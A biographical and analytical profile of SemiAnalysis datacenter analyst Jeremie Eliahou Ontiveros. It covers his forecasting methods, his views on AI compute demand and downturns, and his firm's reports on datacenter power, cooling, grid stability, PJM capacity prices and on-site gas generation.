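# Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros: career, datacenter research and public views on power for AI

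## Education, earlier career and role at SemiAnalysis

Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros leads research on AI datacenters, the power plants and grid connections that supply them, and the companies that make their electrical and cooling equipment. He works at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells analysis of computer chips and AI infrastructure.

Datacenters matter to AI because developers have improved their models largely by using more computing power. They need it to train a model, which means setting its internal values from huge amounts of data, and to run the model for users, which the industry calls inference. More computing power takes more chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), and the chips need a site, cooling and electricity. As Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) pointed out in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, GPUs used for training generally have to be close together so that data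 can pass between them at high speed. So a developer with money and chips can still lack a large enough building with a large enough power supply. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dylan Patel*, SemiAnalysis's founder discusses power as one of the three big bottlenecks, along with logic chips and memory.

The industry measures a large datacenter by the power it can draw, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. In Latitude Media's *Inside the AI power wars*, Eliahou Ontiveros put the cost of building and equipping one gigawatt of AI datacenter at about $50 billion. Much of that money comes from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Some comes from neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips. Datacenters have traditionally bought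 their electricity from the public grid, but some operators now generate it on site. The trade calls this behind-the-meter power because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter.

### The firm

Dylan Patel founded SemiAnalysis, which is known publicly mainly for its newsletter. SemiAnalysis' *Careers* lists more than 318,000 subscribers. The firm also sells data models of particular industries, weekly research for stock-market investors, and consulting. The buyers are institutions, including hyperscalers, neoclouds, hedge funds, private equity firms and government agencies. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel said the firm had about 90 people, with large shares of engineers and former hedge fund employees.

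SemiAnalysis sells to some of the companies whose construction it forecasts, and it provides the detailed data behind its forecasts to paying clients. Outsiders can compare its published totals with what companies later build, but they can seldom check the site-by-site estimates behind them.

### Education and career

Eliahou Ontiveros holds a bachelor's degree from the University of Lille 1 Sciences and Technology, now part of the University of Lille, and a master's degree from IAE Gustave Eiffel, a public university management school in the Paris region. He then worked in long-only public equities investing, according to SemiAnalysis' *Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros*. This means buying shares in listed companies without also betting that other shares will fall. The firm says this work trained him in data analysis and financial modelling. It does not name his earlier employer or say when he joined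 SemiAnalysis or why he left investing.

He was writing for the firm by 13 March 2024, the date of *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*. An undated early SemiAnalysis profile calls him an analyst specialising in datacenter operations and large-scale AI infrastructure. In February 2025 a podcast introduced him as "Technology Analyst". Later that year his AI-Pulse conference speaker page gave his title as "Lead Datacenter and Energy Research", and in 2026 another conference, the RAISE Summit, billed him as head of datacenter and energy infrastructure research. SemiAnalysis now lists him as Managing Director. These titles come from different publishers, so they show that he became more senior but not the date of any promotion.

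### The three models

As Managing Director, he is responsible for three of the firm's data products. The Datacenter Industry Model covers more than 5,000 facilities worldwide. It records each campus's power draw, lease structure, and operating and planned capacity, with regional projections to 2030. The Energy Model estimates how much electricity datacenter construction will require, compares supply with demand for each utility, and estimates where the grid will fall short. It also counts generators and tracks renewable power contracts and waiting times for gas turbines. The Industrials Model covers more than 500 suppliers of power and cooling equipment, from switchgear and transformers to liquid cooling loops. It estimates the whole market from the top down, based on spending per megawatt, and each supplier's revenue from the bottom up.

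On 9 January 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros explained on TBPN, a technology talk show, how SemiAnalysis forecasts when datacenters will open. This account follows TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026), a machine-made summary of the interview. Analysts examine satellite images of hundreds of sites to see when construction begins, then add the time the operator usually takes to finish a building to estimate when it will open. They compare the result with leases signed by datacenter landlords such as Digital Realty and Equinix, and with county and state permit filings, some of which AI agents collect. The forecasts reach six quarters ahead. At the time of the interview, the firm was also developing a computer vision model to recognise the stage of construction from the images.

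The weak point in this procedure is the assumed building time, which varies widely in Eliahou Ontiveros's example of Meta. Meta's older H-shaped datacenters took two to two and a half years to build. A later rectangular design took twelve to fifteen months, and Meta was by then putting up large tents with a target of six months. An analyst who saw Meta break ground and assumed the wrong design could misjudge the opening date by well over a year.

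He also cited a successful forecast about Amazon. In the last quarter of 2024, when many observers thought Amazon was losing ground in AI to Microsoft and Google, the firm saw Amazon's datacenter construction speed up sharply. It inferred that cloud revenue would follow about four quarters later, once the buildings had opened and customers had begun to pay. The reasoning is sound, since a cloud company cannot rent out capacity it has not built. But he chose the example himself, and one correct forecast is little evidence of how often such forecasts are wrong.

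### Interviews and talks

Eliahou Ontiveros first spoke to investors, on Andrew Walker's stock-picking show, Yet Another Value Podcast, which released *SemiAnalysis' Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros on the supply/demand dynamics of AI and data centers* (2025) on 11 February 2025. Walker later called it one of the most popular episodes of the year and invited him back for *SemiAnalysis' Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros on all things datacenter / power* (2025), released on 18 August. In January 2026 he spoke to a technology audience on TBPN. Later that year he explained how AI companies obtain electricity to energy specialists on Catalyst, a Latitude Media podcast hosted by the climate investor Shayle Kann.

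At some events, he has spoken alongside people who run the projects he tracks. SemiAnalysis' *Events* lists him on a 2026 panel about the shortage of computing power with Sachin Katti, who oversees compute strategy at OpenAI, and Anj Midha, an early investor in Anthropic. One of the panel's questions was whether datacenter delays were as bad as rumoured. At another 2026 event, he and Adam Levine of Data4 discussed how OpenAI and Anthropic are changing where and how companies build datacenters. He and his colleague Reyk Knuhtsen also represented the firm at an evening event during the Datacloud Global Congress in Cannes.

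### AI demand and the risk of a downturn

Chip shares fell sharply about two weeks before the February 2025 episode. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released a capable model that it said was cheap to train, and investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips and datacenters as they had assumed. Walker spent a segment on DeepSeek and on Eliahou Ontiveros's worries about AI as an investment.

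In August, Walker raised the same problem with him without mentioning DeepSeek. Cars and aircraft became more efficient once fuel grew expensive. If AI hardware did the same, companies might need only half the power they had planned for, and new datacenters would stand idle. Eliahou Ontiveros told Yet Another Value Podcast that such an oversupply was "completely possible", but he thought market incentives worked against it. Nvidia's chips do far more work per unit of electricity with each generation. An AI company can use the gain to cut its costs or to build a smarter model, and the leading companies choose the smarter model because it earns more. His example was Anthropic, whose models were then the favourite for writing code. Mid-range models earn less because many companies compete to sell them and rivals can build them cheaply through distillation, which means training a small model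 on the output of a large one.

This is a version of Jevons's paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource when they learn to use it more efficiently. As evidence, he pointed to Microsoft's cloud business, where revenue and electricity use had grown roughly together even as the processors improved. But that evidence comes mostly from ordinary cloud computing, and the argument for AI also requires customers to keep paying enough for the best model to cover the cost of the next one.

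Eliahou Ontiveros expected higher spending than bank analysts, who he said were assuming that the big companies' capital expenditure would grow by a high single-digit or low double-digit percentage in 2026 and 2027. Walker put SemiAnalysis's forecast at 35 to 40% for 2026 and 25 to 30% for 2027, with five companies together spending more than half a trillion dollars in 2026. Eliahou Ontiveros attributed the gap to a surge in construction starts on the companies' own datacenters and to the very high rate at which hyperscalers were leasing buildings due to open the following year, which they would then have to fill with equipment. He added that chip industry cycles over fifty years had tended to rise steeply and then fall, while analysts' spreadsheets usually show a gentle slope.

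He applied the second half of that view to AI, saying that a down cycle would come "for sure" at some point. Companies with short customer contracts and long leases would be the most exposed. A neocloud such as CoreWeave might rent GPUs to an AI developer for five years, in a building it has leased for fifteen. If the customer then left and no one replaced it, the neocloud would owe ten more years of rent with no revenue to pay it. Oracle had taken the same risk in Abilene, Texas, where, according to leaked figures, it had a contract of about five years with OpenAI and a lease of about fifteen with the developer Crusoe. Eliahou Ontiveros estimated that Oracle could lose a billion dollars or more a year there. Although SemiAnalysis had published a favourable report on CoreWeave, he agreed "100%" with Walker that the danger was real.

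He was less sure how long the chips would last. Companies were spreading the cost of their servers over about six years in their accounts, which he thought looked reasonable because supercomputer centres had typically kept machines for five or six. But AI companies run GPUs harder, and he called the true lifetime "anyone's guess". If it turned out to be four years, he expected large write-downs. His firm's estimate of an operating margin of about 40% on Oracle's largest AI contracts, before general company costs, depends on the same assumption about chip lifetime.

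### Training and inference

Eliahou Ontiveros said on TBPN that training still used most of AI's power and was growing at about the same rate as inference. Many people in the industry had come to expect by early 2026 that inference would overtake training as the main use of AI datacenters. Every developer had a financial reason to train the model that would bring in the next year's revenue, and none had yet found a point where more computing power stopped helping. TBPN Digest gives no percentages for the split, so the claim rests on SemiAnalysis's private data.

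He argued that OpenAI could run inference for its most power-hungry products from the kind of large, remote campus it builds for training. Smaller datacenters near cities can give users quicker answers, but a research tool or a reasoning model may take minutes to respond, so the fraction of a second that distance adds makes no difference.

He said in August that in a downturn, companies that wanted to save cash would stop contracting for new capacity and move their training GPUs to inference. If training takes most of the power, AI developers could then serve many more users for some time without ordering new buildings. The training demand that he cites as a source of growth would thus deepen the slump for datacenter builders. He concluded that owners who build training sites without backup generators may find them hard to reuse for inference. Training can manage with little or no backup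 power because a job can stop and restart, but customers expect inference to run without interruption.

### Remarks on AI progress, jobs and risk

In the August 2025 and Catalyst interviews, Eliahou Ontiveros gave no date for human-level AI and did not discuss dangers from AI systems themselves or how governments should regulate them. On Catalyst he mentioned a "super AGI scenario" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental work), but only as a case in which builders add 500 GW a year by 2030, and he said he was "not religious" about such growth. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) are more direct in *Datacenters 2027*. They credit giant new campuses with producing models such as GPT-6, and expect the computing power due in 2027 to make AI cheaper and smarter and to speed up its progress, though they do not say by how much.

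When Walker asked about robots, he said he saw no evidence that robotics would advance as fast as language models, which had the text of the internet to learn from, because good data for robots is hard to produce. He thought highly capable humanoid robots were unlikely within the next few years, but added that he was not the firm's main robotics analyst. On jobs, he compared AI to spreadsheets. He said people had expected spreadsheets to put accountants out of work, but the number of accountants rose as they took on other tasks. When Walker objected that no earlier machine had replaced human thinking, he answered tentatively that personal relationships might become more valuable.

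He has written most plainly about the risk to the electricity supply. In *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025) warned that a training run can swing between full power and near idleness in a fraction of a second, which grid engineers never planned for. They wrote that the worst case at gigawatt scale is a blackout for millions of Americans.

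## Reports and co-authors since 2024

Eliahou Ontiveros writes with colleagues, so each report's claims belong to all its authors. He published *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* with Dylan Patel and Daniel Nishball on 13 March 2024, fifteen months before the blackout warning. They estimated AI's electricity use by multiplying the power each chip needs by expected shipments, while many other estimates at the time started from internet traffic or data older than the AI boom. Their method also gave them a forecast of world datacenter demand for 2026.

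### The March 2024 calculation

Their worked example is a cluster of 20,480 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the processors, memory and networking parts in the same server adds about 575 watts. Storage, management servers and switches elsewhere in the cluster bring the total to 1,389 watts per chip, or 28.4 MW for the whole cluster.

This is the cluster's critical IT power, the electrical capacity a datacenter must make available to servers and network equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. The operator has to build or rent all 28.4 MW, even if the equipment seldom uses it all at once.

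To estimate consumption from capacity, the authors applied two factors. They assumed 80% utilisation, or about 22.8 MW, because computers rarely run at their full design power around the clock. They then multiplied by a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.25. PUE is all the power entering the datacenter divided by the power its computing equipment uses, so at 1.25 every watt of computing requires another quarter of a watt for cooling, electrical losses and lighting. The resulting average draw is about 28.4 MW, which matches the critical IT power only because 0.8 times 1.25 equals one. Over a year the cluster uses 249,185 megawatt-hours, which costs $20.7 million at the average US price they used, $0.083 per kilowatt-hour.

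A different PUE changes the bill in proportion:

| PUE | Average draw | Electricity per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 (among the best hyperscaler sites) | 25.0 MW | 219,300 MWh | $18.2 million |
| 1.25 (the example) | 28.4 MW | 249,200 MWh | $20.7 million |
| 1.55 (estimated industry average, 2022) | 35.3 MW | 309,000 MWh | $25.6 million |

The best and the average site differ by about $7 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of the chips. Patel and colleagues attribute 80% of the cost of owning a GPU to capital costs and 20% to hosting, which includes electricity.

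The exact total makes the power per GPU look more certain than it is. Seven months later, the same three authors put a nearly identical cluster at about 25.9 MW, 9% less, without explaining the change. They based the first figure on an Nvidia reference design that they say has more storage than it needs, which may explain the difference.

### Power in and heat out

The later figure comes from *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*, a guide to electrical systems by Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, dated 14 October 2024. They begin by explaining that a wire loses energy in proportion to the square of the current, and that a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. Operators therefore keep the voltage high until the electricity is close to the servers.

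A large campus takes power from transmission lines at 138,000 volts or more. Transformers in its substation lower the voltage to between 11,000 and 33,000 volts. Switchgear (cabinets of circuit breakers and meters) divides the power among smaller transformers beside each data hall, where the servers are. These lower the voltage to 415 volts. The power then flows through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) and along metal bars or cables to the racks, where power supplies and voltage regulators convert it to a form the chips can use.

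Each of the smaller transformers has a diesel generator beside it. If the grid fails, a switch moves the load to the generators, but they need about a minute to reach full output. The UPS covers that gap with batteries that respond within ten milliseconds and typically last five to ten minutes. Operators also buy spare equipment, so a site that needs ten transformers might buy eleven, or twenty for a complete second set. The big substation transformers are usually custom-made and take more than a year to arrive, partly because few manufacturers produce the special steel in their cores.

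Analysts can also use the generators to estimate a building's capacity, which hyperscalers do not publish, because the generators are visible in satellite images. Meta's H-shaped building had up to 36 generators and Google's had 34. Google's generators were larger and its buildings less than half the size, so Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that Google fitted more than three times as much power into each square foot. Meta's low density became a problem when Nvidia designed a rack of 72 GPUs that needs about 130 kilowatts, more than ten times what an average rack used to draw. Meta demolished an H-shaped building that was still under construction and started again with a denser design. Counting generators is only a rule of thumb, and it would fail at a training site with little or no backup power.

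Reyk Knuhtsen joined Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues as a co-author of *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (13 February 2025), which explains how datacenters remove heat. Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. In an air-cooled datacenter, heat passes from the chip into a metal heat sink, and server fans blow it into the room. Cooling units draw the hot air over coils of cold water. The warmed water flows to a chiller, which works like a giant refrigerator. There, a second fluid absorbs the heat and evaporates. A compressor raises that fluid's pressure and temperature so that it can release the heat to the outside air, either directly or through a cooling tower.

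Chillers usually use more energy than anything else in the building except the computers, so hyperscalers avoid running them. They build servers that tolerate intake air above 30°C and cool them with outside air or with water that bypasses the chiller. Slowing the fans also helps. A fan's energy use rises with the cube of its speed, so slowing it by 10% saves 27%. These methods brought Meta's average PUE to 1.08 and Google's to 1.10. But PUE does not count water, and Google evaporates more than a litre for each kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.2 litres at Meta.

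PUE can also mislead about electricity use, because fans inside a server count as computing equipment. Suppose an air-cooled system uses 100 kilowatts, including 10 for its fans, and the building's cooling uses another 20, giving a PUE of 1.20. If liquid cooling removes the fans and nothing else changes, the total falls from 120 to 110 kilowatts, but the PUE rises to 1.22. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also criticised analysts who accept the industry average of about 1.6 without question, since it comes from a survey that largely leaves out hyperscalers. The March 2024 report had quoted a similar average without that caveat.

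### Training loads and the grid

In their 25 June 2025 report on load fluctuations, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues examined how a datacenter might bring down the grid, whereas the electrical guide covers how a grid failure might affect a datacenter.

The GPUs in a training run work in sync, drawing full power while they calculate and much less while they exchange results. Power can fall almost to zero for a few milliseconds while they save a copy of the model, and a network problem can leave them idle for seconds. Cloud datacenters draw steadier power because their many customers run different jobs at different times. Google data cited in the report show swings of about 15 MW at an AI datacenter, compared with 1.5 MW at a cloud one.

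A grid has to match supply with demand at every moment. Voltage and frequency rise when demand suddenly drops and fall when it jumps. The spinning machines in conventional power plants absorb small mismatches through their momentum, but a fossil-fuel plant can change its output by only 5 to 50 MW a minute. Demand from a gigawatt datacenter campus could change by hundreds of megawatts in less than a second.

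The report also describes a danger unrelated to training. When an animal or a tree short-circuits a power line, the voltage can dip several times across a wide area. After repeated dips, a datacenter's UPS may switch the site to its diesel generators and leave it there. The computers keep running, but the grid suddenly loses a huge load. In July 2024, a faulty line caused 1.5 GW of datacenters in Virginia to disconnect, and the local utility prevented a major outage.

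Engineers presented two studies of this problem at a May 2025 meeting of ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. Yunzhi Cheng modelled a fault on a West Texas transmission line and found that 1.5 to 2.5 GW of datacenters would disconnect, depending on the case. Luis Hinojosa calculated that Texas would risk cascading blackouts if it suddenly lost 2.6 GW of demand across the state, or 2.0 GW in West Texas alone. Cheng's worst case exceeds that regional limit, but the mildest does not. The authors expected West Texas datacenters to pass 10 GW quickly, which would increase the danger unless new sites could stay connected through a voltage dip.

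These studies make the blackout risk credible, but their evidence is about datacenters disconnecting from the grid, which one serving ordinary websites could also do. The comparison with the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal is also loose. According to the report, that collapse began with a loss of 2.2 GW of generation, which leaves a grid short of power, whereas Texas would suddenly have too much.

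Engineers already had a crude remedy for the swings, a software setting that gives idle GPUs dummy work to keep their power draw level. At gigawatt scale, the wasted electricity would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Synchronous condensers, large spinning machines that add momentum to the grid, would cost $10 million to $20 million for a 1 GW site. In Cheng's model, 1.3 to 1.9 GW of datacenters remained at risk even with the condensers.

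Batteries can do more, absorbing or releasing hundreds of megawatts within seconds to smooth the swings. They can also keep drawing power from the grid while a UPS resets, so the grid does not lose the load. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed Tesla batteries at its Memphis datacenter. The report takes much of its case for batteries from Tesla, which sells them, but adds a cost that Tesla plays down in its slides. A system for a gigawatt site would cost close to $1 billion, and the owner would still need a UPS and generators.

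### The dispute over household bills

In *Are AI Datacenters Increasing Electric Bills for American Households?*, published on 3 March 2026, Mahesh, Eliahou Ontiveros and Pandey addressed the dispute over what datacenters cost the grid's other customers. They expected household bills in the area served by PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern states, to be about 15% higher in 2026 than before the AI boom. Texas had a similar surge in datacenters, but its prices were roughly stable. They concluded that "the fault is government policy, not AI".

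They blamed PJM's capacity market, which pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. PJM sets the payment in an annual auction. It bases the amount of capacity it tries to buy on a forecast of peak demand, which includes datacenters that do not yet exist. The price was $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024. It rose to $270 the next year, then reached a cap of $329.

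Mahesh and colleagues converted this into a monthly bill. A price of $329 a day is about $13.70 an hour. Average use is about 40% of peak use, so spreading the charge over all the electricity consumed gives $34 per megawatt-hour, or 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household using 880 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $30, compared with less than $3 at the old price. This assumes the household bears the full auction price. PJM (2026) points out that customers are not exposed to that price if their suppliers own power plants or have separate contracts with them.

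Texas has no capacity auction. Its power plants earn extra when electricity is scarce and the price can reach $5,000 per megawatt-hour. Over the previous year, the price of electricity for future delivery had risen by 11–17% in Texas and 12–20% in PJM, so the main difference was the capacity charge. But Texas has also added a lot of solar, wind and battery capacity, and it can change its rules without other states' agreement. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the auction from that of building more supply.

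PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes much of the increase to datacenters. It reran the first of the expensive auctions without them, and the cost fell by $9.33 billion, or 64%. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive in July 2026 that datacenters accounted for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four auctions. Most of the datacenter cost comes from expected demand. The monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the December 2025 auction to datacenters, and Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of that was for datacenters not yet built.

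The monitor's analysis removes the datacenters from PJM's auction, while Mahesh and colleagues keep them and consider a different market. Both can be right, because a small change in demand has a very large effect on price when supply is nearly exhausted. In an August follow-up, *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt PJM's planning model. They argued that PJM's version ignores the extra output of gas plants in cold air and gives plants too little credit for winter-proofing. By their estimate, correcting both would have lowered PJM's requirement in the first expensive auction by 2.7 GW, enough to halve the price and save $6.7 billion. That saving and the monitor's $9.33 billion together exceed the cost of the whole auction, so the two figures can't be treated as separate shares of the total.

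Boswall and colleagues also accept that customers pay for growth in every market they compared. They object that PJM pays existing plants the same high price needed to attract new ones. This claim is better supported than the verdict in March that AI was not at fault, because datacenter growth started the price increase and the auction's design made it much larger. New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) likewise points both to datacenter growth and to uncertainty about PJM's reforms, which has discouraged investment in new plants.

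Eliahou Ontiveros co-wrote both SemiAnalysis reports, which give conflicting accounts of Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. In March, Mahesh and colleagues said PJM had lost about 21 GW of generation, or 15% of the capacity it had paid for, and treated this as proof that high prices had not made the supply reliable. In August, Boswall and colleagues put the loss at 18 to 19 GW, or 10%, and cited it as evidence that the plants had become more reliable.

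The monitor and SemiAnalysis now agree more on forecasting. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* on 19 November that the monitor and state ratepayer advocates wanted PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed datacenters from the forecast. They warned that customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily.

### Co-authors

His early co-authors were mostly Patel and Nishball. His name is on two of the ten posts that SemiAnalysis lists from 30 May to 3 October 2024, both with Patel and Nishball. In 2025, it is on four of the ten listed from 5 February to 28 April and three of the ten listed from 16 May to 11 July. Patel shares the byline on all nine, but Nishball appears on only two of the seven from 2025, when Knuhtsen, Pandey and Maya Barkin began to appear as co-authors. The newsletter puts Eliahou Ontiveros first on the cooling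 report while the firm's archive puts Patel first, so the order of names is a poor guide to who did the work.

Nishball's other work covers computer networks for AI and the economics of renting out GPUs. Knuhtsen has written about robotics as well as datacenters, and Barkin worked on reports about Microsoft's construction slowdown and the effect of tariffs. Pandey worked on resource planning at electric utilities in New England and now covers the grid, power markets and on-site generation, according to SemiAnalysis' *Ajey Pandey*.

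By 2026 some of the lead authors were energy specialists. Boswall was first author of the reconstruction of PJM's model. Aishwarya Mahesh came from outside SemiAnalysis. Reletter, a newsletter directory, describes Mahesh as an energy quant at ADM Investor Services, a futures broker that collaborated with SemiAnalysis on the report about household bills.

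## The argument that datacenters must generate their own power

Since 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and his colleagues have argued that the largest AI datacenters will have to run on their own power plants. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) described the plants that AI companies had begun to build. It was published on 30 December, and its subtitle begins "Bring Your Own Generation, Sayonara Electric Grid". *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), published on 25 June, estimated how far the grid would fall short.

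They forecast that developers will add 21 GW of US datacenters in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. They expect the grid to gain only about 15 GW a year of reliable capacity, rising to 20 GW or more by the end of the decade. Factories and other customers need part of that. By their calculation, the grid's spare capacity is already close to zero and will turn negative by 2027. They conclude that from 2028, well over half of new US datacenter capacity will use behind-the-meter power.

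The arithmetic supports the argument if the forecasts are correct. Datacenter additions that quadruple in four years at a steady rate would reach 42 GW in 2028. Even if datacenters took all 15 GW of that year's new grid capacity, the other 27 GW, or 64%, would need another source of power. Both the datacenter forecast and the supply forecast are disputed.

### How much supply the grid is gaining

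Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues use satellite images to track power plant construction, as SemiAnalysis does for datacenters. They expect the US to add less than 10 GW of gas-fired capacity in each of 2026 and 2027. Gas turbines and the large transformers that go with them now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months.

PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) lists about 57 GW of projects that have finished the grid operator's studies. But since 2020, developers have cancelled about 24 GW of projects after signing connection agreements. PJM blames local permits and slow suppliers. It has a reason to favor that explanation, since critics blame its own approval process. Still, the cancellations show that approval alone doesn't get a plant built.

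Shayle Kann, the host of Catalyst, told Eliahou Ontiveros in the Latitude Media interview that he expected the grid to add much more. He guessed, off the top of his head, that it would add 10 to 15 GW of gas a year, plus 20 GW of solar and batteries after discounting them for reliability, or about 35 GW in total. If he is right, only 7 GW of the 42 GW in 2028 would lack grid supply, which is 17% rather than well over half. In 2030 the gap would still be 49 GW out of 84 GW, or 58%. Kann's figure would therefore delay the shift to on-site power by a year or two if datacenter construction grows as fast as SemiAnalysis expects.

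### Why a new solar plant or battery counts for less

Much of the disagreement is about effective load carrying capability (ELCC), the share of a plant's nameplate capacity that planners count on when supply is scarce. A 100 MW solar plant with an ELCC of 10% counts as 10 MW.

Suppose demand on a grid peaks at 100 GW at 5 p.m. and is still 95 GW at 8 p.m., after sunset. Solar panels that produce 5 GW in the late afternoon reduce the peak that other plants must supply from 100 GW to 95 GW. A second batch lowers the afternoon figure again but produces nothing at 8 p.m., so the grid still needs 95 GW from other plants. Batteries also become less useful as a grid adds more of them. A four-hour battery can cover a four-hour shortage, but once a grid has enough of these batteries, the remaining shortages are longer, and another four-hour battery would run out before they ended.

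PJM's ratings support only part of this. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2026/2027 Base Residual Auction* rates solar panels that follow the sun at 13% and four-hour batteries at 57%. In PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction*, solar falls to 10% and batteries rise to 59%. Gas plants are also rated well below 100%, with a simple gas turbine at 67%. PJM forecasts that onshore wind will rise from 34% to 41% by 2031, then fall to 18% by 2042. PJM explains that as wind farms multiply, the risk of shortages shifts to days when most of them are idle. Solar has a different handicap, because PJM is increasingly concerned about winter mornings around dawn.

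Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the US to add more than 20 GW each of solar and batteries a year, but call their contribution "minimal" after the discount. At PJM's current ratings, 20 GW of solar would count as 2 GW and 20 GW of four-hour batteries as nearly 12 GW. The total, about 14 GW before any gas, is less than Kann's 20 GW but not minimal. PJM's ratings don't apply in other regions, and in some congested parts of Texas planners give new solar no credit. Plant closures may also explain some of the difference, since the 15 GW is a net figure. Still, the supply forecast looks most likely to be too low on batteries.

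### Headroom in PJM

Grid headroom is the supply a grid can count on, minus peak demand and required reserves. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues illustrate it with PJM's December 2025 auction, which bought capacity for the year starting in June 2027. They write that the auction cleared about 134,478 MW and left PJM about 6,517 MW short. Both numbers are correct, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues leave out some of the figures needed to calculate the shortfall from the cleared capacity.

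PJM expected peak demand of 164,579 MW, according to Langbein's *27/28 BRA Results* (2025). To keep shortages to about one day in ten years, it wants installed capacity 20% above that peak, or about 197,000 MW. On average, it counts on 77.2% of its plants' nameplate capacity, so its requirement is 0.926 (1.20 × 0.772) times the peak, or 152,400 MW. The requirement is below the peak because PJM has already marked each plant down for the hours when shortages are most likely.

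PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) lists 134,478 MW that cleared the auction and 11,299 MW committed by utilities that supply their own customers outside it. The total, 145,777 MW, is 6,623 MW less than the requirement. PJM then subtracts 106.5 MW for customers who have agreed to use less when prices are high, which leaves a shortfall of 6,517 MW. Leaving out the utilities' own capacity would make the shortfall appear to be almost 18 GW.

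The next auction, in July 2026, went no better. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) puts the shortfall at 6,831 MW and the contribution of new plants at just 317 MW. PJM adds that such a shortage leaves it with thinner reserves and greater risk, but does not necessarily mean it will fail to serve its customers. Its peak forecast already includes planned datacenters, so adding their demand to the shortfall would count that demand twice.

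The claim that headroom turns negative by 2027 covers the whole country, not only PJM, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues base it on their own model. They also cite NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids and sees a risk of shortages in 13 of 23 areas. But NERC's assessment covers a ten-year period, so it doesn't confirm the 2027 date.

### What the buyer wants

"Power is revenue for Anthropic," Eliahou Ontiveros said on Catalyst. Anthropic had about 1.5 GW of capacity at the end of 2025 and wanted more than 10 GW in 2027, an increase he compared to building another Google in two years. It could not commit tens of billions of dollars to a site without knowing when the power would arrive. He said every US developer could describe a utility that promised up to a gigawatt by 2027, then two months later offered 100 MW in 2029. The utility faces no penalty for this. A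 company with its own generators still faces delays, but it controls more of the schedule.

His colleagues' estimates of what a gigawatt earns vary widely. Pandey and colleagues used $10 billion to $12 billion a year, the revenue from renting out AI computing power. Nine months later, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, wrote that a company selling access to its own models could earn $100 billion. They put the cost of a power plant for a gigawatt of computing at about $5 billion and concluded that an AI developer could recover it in 20 days. At the older figure, recovering it would take five or six months, but a year's delay would still lose more revenue than the plant costs.

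Kann accepted that the grid was too slow but disagreed about the cause. He thought generation was less of a constraint than transmission lines, substations and high-voltage transformers, which can take three years to arrive. Eliahou Ontiveros replied that it was both. His June report partly supports Kann. In its example, a utility postpones a 500 MW connection from 2027 to 2029 because transformers and circuit breakers are late, with no mention of a lack of power plants.

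A company that generates its own power avoids most of this wait, whichever of them is right. But if wires are the tighter limit, neither building more power plants for the grid nor the auction reforms that SemiAnalysis recommends will help datacenters much.

### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

Most on-site plants burn natural gas. The best generator for a site depends on how soon the owner can get it and whether it will serve as backup once the site connects to the grid. The figures below come from Pandey and colleagues (December 2025), except for the fuel cell's start-up time and availability, which come from the Catalyst interview.

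| Generator | Cost per kilowatt | Wait for equipment | Installation | Cold start to full power | Use as backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine (an adapted jet engine) | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks | 5–10 minutes | Good |
| Industrial gas turbine | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Weeks | About 20 minutes | Needs batteries or diesel to cover the start |
| Reciprocating engine (pistons, as in a car) | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Weeks for small units, up to 10 months for larger ones | About 10 minutes | Good |
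| Fuel cell | $3,000–4,000 | Shorter than for turbines | Weeks | About two days | Poor |

The largest gas turbines are more efficient, especially when a second turbine runs on steam made from their exhaust. But such a plant takes about two years to install, and by September 2026 manufacturers were sold out through 2030.

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Bloom Energy, the main supplier, can install them quickly, but they must stay extremely hot. On Catalyst, which Bloom sponsors, Eliahou Ontiveros called them "really bad" as bridge power, a temporary supply until a datacenter connects to the grid. He said a datacenter that chose them would be "basically islanded for life" unless its owner later moved them to another site. He still expected Bloom to do very well, because it could expand its factories faster than the turbine makers.

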